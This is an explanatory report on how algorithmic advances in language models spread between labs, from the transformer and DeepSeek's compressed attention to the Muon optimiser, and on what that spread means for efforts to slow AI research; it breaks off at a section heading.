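# Which algorithmic advances in AI spread easily, which do not, and what this means for slowing research

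## What algorithmic progress is and what can stop it from spreading

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets an AI model reach the same capability with less computation. Algorithmic progress, bigger computers and more data together account for most of the gain in what AI models can do since the early 2010s. Diffusion is the spread of a method from the lab that found it to others able to use it, and some methods spread more readily than others. A note in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, distinguishes methods that can be explained in a paper or a conversation from those that depend on large libraries of training tasks, particular chips, very large training runs or skill that nobody has written down.

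The distinction matters for any research slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction, by agreement or law, in the pace of research that makes AI more capable. If an advance is an idea that can be explained briefly, one lab's discovery soon speeds up the others, and a ban has to cover what researchers think and tell each other. An advance that requires a data center full of chips or an expensive collection of training tasks spreads more slowly, and inspectors can count the chips or tasks.

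### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and training is the search for good weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, and at each point the network predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A rule called the optimiser then uses the measured errors to adjust the weights so that the same predictions would be slightly better. This cycle repeats across the whole body of text. Developers track the average error on text that they have kept out of training. This error is called the "loss" or log-perplexity, and a lower value is better.

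Pretraining produces a broad predictor that is awkward to use, and post-training turns it into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers train it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes highly scored attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out. Pachocki calls this picture simplified. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. OpenAI's figures partly fit this. Its base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then improved steeply in 2026.

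Training has three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power determines how many calculations the developer can run, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a network of 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Data is what the network learns from. Algorithms, which include the network's layout, the optimiser and the training recipe, determine how much the network learns from each calculation and each token.

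### Turning a better method into an amount of computing

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which computing would have to grow to match a method's benefit. In a simple example from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an innovation that halves the computing needed to reach a certain loss has a gain of 2.

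In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a lab might calculate a year's gain. The lab trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better model, using newer methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From how performance rose with compute under the 2025 methods, the lab estimates that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about 3.3.

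Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by that gain. Here it is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the 2025 figure. The lab tripled its training compute, and better methods supplied the other factor of 3.3. This calculation treats the gain as a fixed number for simplicity, but some methods give larger gains in larger training runs.

### How fast methods improve

Nobody knows the rate well. Ho and colleagues estimated it from about 230 language models, starting from an equation that relates loss L to the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

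L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the other two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The researchers then let each weight and each token count for more each year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the record. By their estimate, the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain each year. Growth in computing still contributed more to performance over the period than better methods did.

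Later estimates are higher and very uncertain. In a February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, collected estimates ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The newsletter's author guessed around 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and said this number might change from day to day. Across that interval, a lab limited to methods two years old would need between 4 and 2,500 times as much computing power as its rivals to match them.

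Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because data is missing. Labs often don't disclose their training compute, public figures for post-training are especially scarce, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a long series. Simple comparisons can then mislead badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Compounding that fivefold gain over twelve months would imply a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

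One common way of estimating the rate of algorithmic progress assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given moment and, in effect, that every method spreads instantly. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this assumption clearly false. It cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

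It is also unclear how much of the progress is algorithmic. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year implies a millionfold difference in efficiency, and their designs do not seem different enough to explain that. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better data may explain much of the gap. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the older model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, though that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The newsletter does not treat data as the full answer, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Ho and colleagues also could not separate the effect of better data from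 that of better use of data. If data does account for much of the gain, a rival who learns that a lab filters its text carefully still has to do the filtering to benefit.

Most of this evidence predates 2026, and the pace has since picked up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Better methods and more computing both lower this figure, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-running investments in both. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the metric misses post-training entirely, and reports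 Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

Anthropic's recent gains are harder to attribute to computing power. After an 11-week investigation, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* So Epoch AI's February guess may already be too low for the leading labs.

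### What makes a method easy or hard to keep in

We can't tell from an average rate of progress which methods spread easily. The most useful vocabulary for that question comes from research on how to stop them spreading. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, examines what a lab would have to do to protect its "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. This definition is wider than the progress Ho and colleagues measured, because it covers post-training and the running of finished models as well as pretraining. It is narrower on data, since it includes new ways of cleaning data but excludes the raw data itself.

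Four properties affect how easily an insight gets out of an organisation. The first is size. A prompt format takes a few sentences to explain, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, meaning how many people inside the organisation need the insight to do their jobs. The third is medium, meaning where the insight is held, such as in source code, a design document, a slide deck or an expert's memory. An insight is often held in several of these, and a training recipe that exists in code, in documentation and in its developers' heads can leak by all three routes. The fourth is observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer about the insight from the product. Anyone can see that a model reasons at length before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

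RAND's other two properties describe an insight's value to someone else. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other model families, chips and tasks. Shelf life, which can be weeks or years, is how long the insight stays valuable before something better replaces it or another group finds it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It is among the most consequential ideas in the field, and compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their judgement draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, and nobody has checked it by counting actual leaks. Still, the example is convincing, and it explains why RAND's five security levels cover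 staff and conversations as well as computers.

### Four meanings of "hard to share"

RAND's subject is theft and leakage, but methods also spread through publication, hiring and rivals working them out independently. The broader question for diffusion is therefore what an outsider still lacks. There are four common answers, which discussions of AI competition tend to conflate.

An outsider may not know the method because the lab keeps it secret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that disclosure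 risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His defence assumes that rivals could use the redacted information if they had it. That may be right, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

An outsider may also know exactly what is missing but be unable to rebuild it cheaply. RL environments are the most likely example. Each is a software setting, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks. It also needs a grader, which is a program or model that scores the attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including environments.

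Sometimes other labs lack tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but have not written down and may be unable to write down. It spreads when the people who have it change jobs. Tacit knowledge is easy to suggest as an explanation but hard to demonstrate, because a lab that was slow to follow may only have lacked chips or interest.

Finally, the outsider may have a complete description of a method but no use for it, because the method helps only on certain chips or in very large training runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could still sell it.

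One way to tell the four barriers apart is to imagine a lab giving up its advantages in a method one at a time. Publishing a full and honest paper removes secrecy. Handing over every environment and line of code also removes the cost of rebuilding them. If the lab's engineers then move to other employers, they take their unwritten skill with them. If others still cannot use the method, the remaining barrier is hardware or scale.

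This report uses these four obstacles to assess the cases that follow, from network designs to chip-specific engineering. Few methods face only one of them. A method can be secret, partly unwritten and useless to a small lab all at once, so a long delay before others caught up is evidence for a particular obstacle only if the others can be ruled out.

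## Architectures: the transformer and compressed attention

A model's architecture specifies which calculations its network performs on a text, in what order and at what size. It doesn't include the weights. Architectures are the clearest case of an advance that spreads easily. The most important one, the transformer, went from a Google paper to a rival lab's model in about a year, and later ones have spread between companies in China, India, South Korea and France.

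### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The right vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" came earlier, so the network has to move information between tokens. Attention does this. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the token itself and all earlier ones, then averages their values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match best.

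Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote this as:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and dₖ is the length of a key. QKᵀ contains a matching score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing by √dₖ keeps long keys from producing scores so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, which would give the optimiser almost no signal about how to improve.

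Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A large model repeats these two steps in dozens of layers.

### The spread of the transformer

Before the transformer, translation systems attached attention to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrence and relied on attention to connect the tokens. This let chips process a whole training text at once. Their smaller model trained in 12 hours on eight chips and beat every published English-to-German system, with a fraction of the usual training compute.

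The transformer paper gave the formula, the layer sizes and the optimiser settings, and Google released the code. OpenAI built its first GPT on the transformer in 2018, and another Google team published BERT in 2019. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) lists both as notable follow-up work and calls the transformer the dominant approach to language tasks.

The transformer has also lasted. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Meta's Llama 4 (2025) and finds them surprisingly similar in structure. Developers have changed how the network encodes word order, replaced one simple function with another in the feed-forward step, and made attention more efficient.

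### Compressing what the model has to remember

Compressed forms of attention reduce the memory a model uses to generate text. A model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It stores these in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recalculating them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and in a long text it can fill the chip's memory.

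Two fixes came before DeepSeek's. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all the heads share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, from 2023, each group of heads shares a set. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), both save memory but perform worse than ordinary attention.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. MLA stores one short vector for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps, here in simplified notation:

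c = W₁h (compress)

k = W₂c and v = W₃c (rebuild the keys and values)

Here h is the token's vector, with 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V3, and c is the compressed vector, with 512. Training finds the three matrices. The model also keeps a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, which records the token's position. The compression is less drastic than it looks, because ordinary attention would calculate 32,768 numbers from the 7,168 in h by multiplication and addition, so most of them could be calculated from the rest.

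DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention with the same heads would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576, about 57 times fewer. The table extends this to all 61 layers, at two bytes per number.

| Type of attention | Numbers stored per token and layer | Memory for a text of 128,000 tokens |
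|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 heads | 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 32 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 9 GB |

The 57-fold saving somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, because developers of large models had already moved to grouped-query attention. Compared with an eight-group version of that, MLA's saving is about 3.6-fold, which is still a lot for a company that serves long texts to many users at once.

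### Mixture-of-experts layers

DeepSeek-V3 also changes the feed-forward step. In a mixture-of-experts layer, many small networks, called experts, replace one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers have 256 experts to choose from, plus one that always runs. The router picks eight, so processing each token requires computation with only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

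The router can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with little training. To correct this, DeepSeek adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises it for underused ones. An engineer could explain this rule to a colleague in under a minute.

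Mixture-of-experts designs spread much more slowly than the transformer did, though they were never secret. The idea dates from 1991, and Google researchers applied it to language models in 2017. Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, still used ordinary feed-forward layers, while Llama 4, released in 2025, uses experts (*LIMINAL*, 2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason for such delays: experts help mainly in very large models and take a lot of engineering to spread across many chips.

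### The changes of 2026

MLA shrinks each stored entry, but the number of entries still grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model that DeepSeek previewed in April, describes two ways to store fewer entries. Compressed sparse attention merges neighbouring entries, reducing their number by a factor of four according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, and then uses only the most relevant merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges many more at a time and uses all the merged entries. The larger V4 model combines the two methods, and at a million tokens its cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor V3.2's. The drawback, as Raschka notes, is that the model can use older text only in compressed form.

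V4 also changes how layers connect. In an ordinary transformer each layer adds its output to its input, so a running total passes up through the network. An earlier proposal, hyper-connections, replaces that total with several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer:

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

X holds the streams and F is the layer. A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. This could happen if B enlarged the streams at each layer. An increase of 10% per layer would make them over 300 times larger after 61 layers.

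DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires that B contain no negative numbers and that each of its rows and columns add up to 1. Such a matrix can move the signal between streams but cannot amplify it, however many layers there are. To enforce this, the software makes every entry positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. An experienced engineer could write a basic version from this paragraph, though making it run fast in a large model takes more work.

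### Who adopted these designs, and how quickly

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has dated fact sheets on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Every 2026 model there with more than 100 billion parameters uses mixture-of-experts layers. The table shows some adopters of DeepSeek's other designs. The date for mHC is that of its first paper, as listed in the online guide *DeepSeek V4*.

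| Design | First described | Adopter | Adopter's release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | May 2024 | GLM-5 (Zhipu AI, China) | February 2026 | 21 months |
| MLA | May 2024 | Sarvam's 105-billion-weight model (India) | March 2026 | 22 months |
| MLA | May 2024 | Mistral's small model (France) | March 2026 | 22 months |
| mHC | December 2025 | Motif Technologies' 314-billion-weight model (South Korea) | July 2026 | 7 months |
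| mHC | December 2025 | A GLM model (Zhipu AI, China) | August 2026 | 8 months |
| mHC | December 2025 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash (Baidu, China) | November 2026 | 10 months |
| Heavily compressed attention | April 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash (Baidu, China) | November 2026 | 6 months |

These delays overstate how long it takes to learn a design. They include the months needed to train and release a new model, and they leave out earlier adopters. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K2.5 with MLA in January 2026, but its previous model, K2, already used the design. Researchers outside DeepSeek were quicker still. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers on converting existing models to MLA, both from February 2025, nine months after DeepSeek introduced it.

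Much of the remaining delay seems to be by choice. Sarvam released two models on the same day, the larger with MLA and the smaller with grouped-query attention, so it knew how to build both. Meta, MiniMax and Thinking Machines Lab were still releasing models with forms of grouped-query attention in the autumn of 2026, more than two years after DeepSeek published MLA. Some labs also tried other ways of saving memory, such as Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. On July 22, 2026, the South Korean company Upstage released a model that used it, five days before Moonshot released its own flagship with the same mechanism.

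It is harder to tell which sources the adopters learned from. The GLM-5 developers cite a paper for MLA, but DeepSeek had also released working code and weights, and any of these could have been enough.

### Why a design is hard to keep in

An architecture can be described briefly. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) describes the whole layout of DeepSeek-V3, including MLA and the experts, in a short program built from standard parts. Rebuilding an architecture also requires no special data, and a copier can test it in a small model before paying to train a large one.

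Releasing a model's weights makes its design public even without a paper. The weights file contains only labelled blocks of numbers, so to run the model, a user also has to know which block multiplies what, and in what order. Developers therefore release the weights with code that performs the calculations and a settings file that lists the numbers of layers, heads and experts. *Open DeepSeek-V4*, by a Hugging Face user, reconstructs the V4 architecture from DeepSeek's report and its official code for running the model.

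The same applies to companies that keep their best models closed. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, Raschka could trace how the design had changed since GPT-2, including the addition of mixture-of-experts layers and attention that covers only nearby tokens. The release did not show whether OpenAI's flagship models share that design.

### What outsiders still lack

The leading closed labs no longer publish their architectures. The blogger boringbot, in *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers anything comparable to DeepSeek's report. This secrecy limits research as well as copying. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that a University of Chicago team studying the history of these methods focused on well-documented model families: early GPT models, BERT, Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek. The delays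 in the table therefore come from designs that their inventors chose to share, and they are weak evidence of how fast a secret design would get out.

Secrecy also makes the exchange of ideas one-sided. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that labs with the most computing power can copy from labs with less, especially when those labs release their models. Anthropic or OpenAI could be using MLA today without outsiders knowing. A customer might notice low prices for long texts, but cheaper chips or a smaller model could also explain them.

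Even a full description of an architecture leaves out the failed attempts. "Attention Is All You Need" credits one contributor with testing "countless model variants" but reports about 20. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. In some of those trials, DeepSeek tested its load-balancing rule by training models of up to 229 billion weights with and without it. At an estimated six FLOP per active weight per training token, each of the larger runs took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 2% of V3's own pretraining. A lab that copies the rule doesn't need to repeat those runs.

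That saving shrinks when the copier's circumstances differ from the inventor's, as happened with GLM-5. DeepSeek trained V3 with the AdamW optimiser, while Zhipu AI used a newer one, Muon. According to *GLM-5* (2026), MLA with 576 stored numbers then performed worse than grouped-query attention with 2,048. DeepSeek's description was accurate, but DeepSeek had not tested MLA with Muon for V3. Zhipu AI's engineers closed the gap by letting Muon adjust the weights of different heads at different scales. They also found that DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit the H800 chip, so for other hardware they cut the number by a third and made each head larger.

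Copying therefore doesn't remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI reports that Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which both draw on other labs' ideas, still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. But Zhipu AI's obstacle was modest and temporary. The company published its fix, called Muon Split, so the next lab to combine MLA with Muon can start from it.

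## Optimisers: how Muon spread from a blog post

For years, nearly every language-model developer used the optimiser AdamW to adjust a model's weights during training. Muon, now its main rival, first appeared in an online speed contest in October 2024, and nine months later Moonshot released a trillion-weight model trained with it. The people who scaled Muon up published most of the problems they had, so the case is unusually well documented.

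### From AdamW to Muon

After each batch of text, the software calculates a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser could simply move each weight a little in the opposite direction. But gradients are noisy, and some are far larger than others. AdamW therefore keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then changes the weight w as follows:

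w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps about the same size whether a weight's gradients are small or large. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

AdamW rescales each weight separately and, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out, ignores the fact that the weights form matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In a typical update a few directions have large singular values and the rest have tiny ones, so training moves the network mainly along those few. Muon makes them roughly equal, in three steps:

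1. Add the new gradient G to a fading total of earlier ones: M ← μM + G, with μ around 0.95.
2. Push the singular values of M towards 1, and call the result O.
3. Update the weights: W ← W − ηO.

Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow. Muon instead divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies this formula, a Newton-Schulz iteration, five times:

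X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round turns every singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves the directions alone. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.01 becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The tenfold gap between them has gone. Neither value settles at exactly 1, but training turns out not to need that.

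The iteration runs quickly because it consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do fastest, and it works with low-precision numbers. For a square matrix with m rows, one round takes about 6m³ FLOP. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6m²B FLOP, using the standard estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. Five rounds therefore increase the compute by a fraction 5m/B. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with m = 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, this is 0.5%. Muon also saves memory because it stores one running total per weight, while AdamW stores two averages.

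### A contest instead of a paper

Entrants in the contest train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. According to the record table in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, the starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. Keller Jordan cut it to 31.4 minutes in June, partly by tuning the learning rate, and to 24.9 minutes on October 4 by introducing Muon. Jordan published a blog post explaining Muon later that year.

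The underlying idea was older. Khona and colleagues show that Muon's update is the same as that of Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, with its running averages switched off. Other researchers had also published rules that equalise singular values, with little effect on practice. The contest supplied better evidence that such a rule was worth using. Jordan complained that the research literature was full of optimisers that had beaten a badly tuned AdamW and then disappeared. In the contest, anyone who could beat Muon with a well-tuned AdamW could have claimed the record. Nobody did, and the next 12 records, set by seven different people, all used Muon.

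Contests also spread methods that are never published in a journal. The record later fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the latest improvements existed only in the repository. Anyone can read them there, but a lab that follows only published papers would miss them. AI agents now take part too. Prime Intellect released logs of about 10,000 of its agents' runs and found that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but relied on human records for new ideas.

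A win in this contest proves little about large models, though, because the contest began as a race to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights.

### What had to be added for large models

In February 2025, Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew and trained on more text. The weights and the layers' outputs kept growing, beyond the range that a 16-bit number format represents precisely. Moonshot fixed this by adding AdamW's weight decay, which Jordan's version had left out. In a test on a model with 800 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

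Moonshot also had to correct the size of the steps. After the Newton-Schulz rounds, a matrix whose longer side is n has entries of typical size 1/√n, so the largest matrices were getting the smallest steps. Multiplying each update by 0.2√n removes this difference and makes the steps about as big as AdamW's. A lab can then keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned for AdamW, which makes switching much easier.

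The remaining obstacle was dividing the work between chips. AdamW updates each weight separately, so engineers can split a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the whole matrix to calculate an update. Moonshot's software collects the pieces, calculates the full update and keeps only the part each chip needs. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimiser, objects that several chips then repeat the same calculation, so that code cannot achieve the 0.5% estimated for a model of Llama's size. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA later avoided splitting matrices between data-parallel chips by giving each chip whole matrices to update.

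Moonshot released its code and a 16-billion-weight model, Moonlight, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues ran separate tests on models of 399 million to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that Muon needs about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needs to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9.

A further problem appeared only in bigger models. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (July 2025) describes a test model of 53 billion weights in which some attention scores passed 1,000. At such values training often becomes unstable. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every step. If S is above 100, the software multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, it halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. Heads that use MLA need a slightly different version because they share one of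 their keys. Using Muon with QK-Clip, a combination called MuonClip, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single sudden jump in the loss. The report includes the whole algorithm.

### Muon in the models of 2026

Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-5, with its own adjustment for attention heads. DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in April 2026, citing faster and more stable training. V4's version includes weight decay and the same √n scaling, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Deep Dive*. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) explains that DeepSeek kept AdamW for a few parts of the network, such as the layer that turns tokens into vectors. DeepSeek rescales the queries and keys directly to keep attention scores from exploding. Moonshot had ruled out that method for Kimi K2 because MLA never rebuilds its keys in full when the model is running.

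Ordinary developers no longer need to write the code for Muon themselves, because PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, now includes it. Users can choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

DeepSeek-V4 came 18 months after Muon's first contest record and 14 months after Moonshot's paper. Part of that delay comes from the timing of pretraining runs rather than from learning the method. Liu and colleagues found no significant advantage from Muon when they fine-tuned a model pretrained with AdamW, so a lab with such a model has to wait for its next full pretraining run to benefit.

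### How large is the advantage?

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) soon challenged Moonshot's estimate that Muon nearly halves the compute needed for training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, they suspected that researchers were comparing new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW, and found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a model of 100 million weights made AdamW almost twice as fast.

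Their test covered AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. For the 1.2-billion-weight model, they predicted the best settings from the pattern in the smaller ones. They then calculated how much more text AdamW would need to match each alternative's final loss.

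No optimiser beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. Muon and similar methods beat it by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 in the smaller models, but by only 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a model of 7 billion weights trained on the standard amount of text.

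They also criticised comparisons made partway through training, because the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls towards the end. One of Moonshot's best-looking results is such a comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens, with neither model fully trained, Moonlight scored 37.2 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, against 29.3 for a matching model trained with AdamW.

Moonshot's fitted curves also suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. Loss falls with computing C as C^−0.054 under AdamW and as C^−0.052 under Muon, so the two curves slowly converge. If these fits hold, Muon's gain drops by about 8% with every tenfold increase in computing, from 1.9 to roughly 1.4 at the size of Kimi K2. This is only a rough guess, because the two exponents are so close together.

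Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in December 2025 with *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, which argued that the shrinkage comes from poor settings in the larger models. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a network grows. Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4 at every size they tried when they followed these rules, but the advantage quickly vanished when they didn't.

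| Test | Model sizes (weights) | How the researchers chose Muon's settings | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 399 million to 1.5 billion | Reused AdamW's tuned settings | About 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Tuned separately; only the learning rate adjusted for size | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Learning rate and weight decay adjusted for size | About 1.4 throughout |

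Results can differ this much because loss falls slowly as computing increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can shift the estimated computing by 40%, so a slightly wrong learning rate can create or erase an optimiser's entire advantage. Their explanation of the shrinkage is plausible, but their largest model was only slightly larger than Wen's.

The best evidence on larger models comes from Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. At the same batch size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics benchmarks, against 79.7 with AdamW, and the coding averages were the same. The model saw about 1,000 tokens per active weight, and Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's advantage grows with the amount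 of text, so this result doesn't refute their forecast for 7 billion weights. But leading labs also train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so NVIDIA's test is more relevant to them.

Muon also handles large batches well, a benefit that token counts don't measure. Larger batches let more chips work at once, so training finishes sooner. In NVIDIA's tests, AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

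Muon probably saves compute in large models, but less than Moonshot's first estimate suggested. Nobody has published a full-size comparison with a separately tuned AdamW, which would mean paying for a second training run as large as Kimi K2's.

### What a lab still had to pay for

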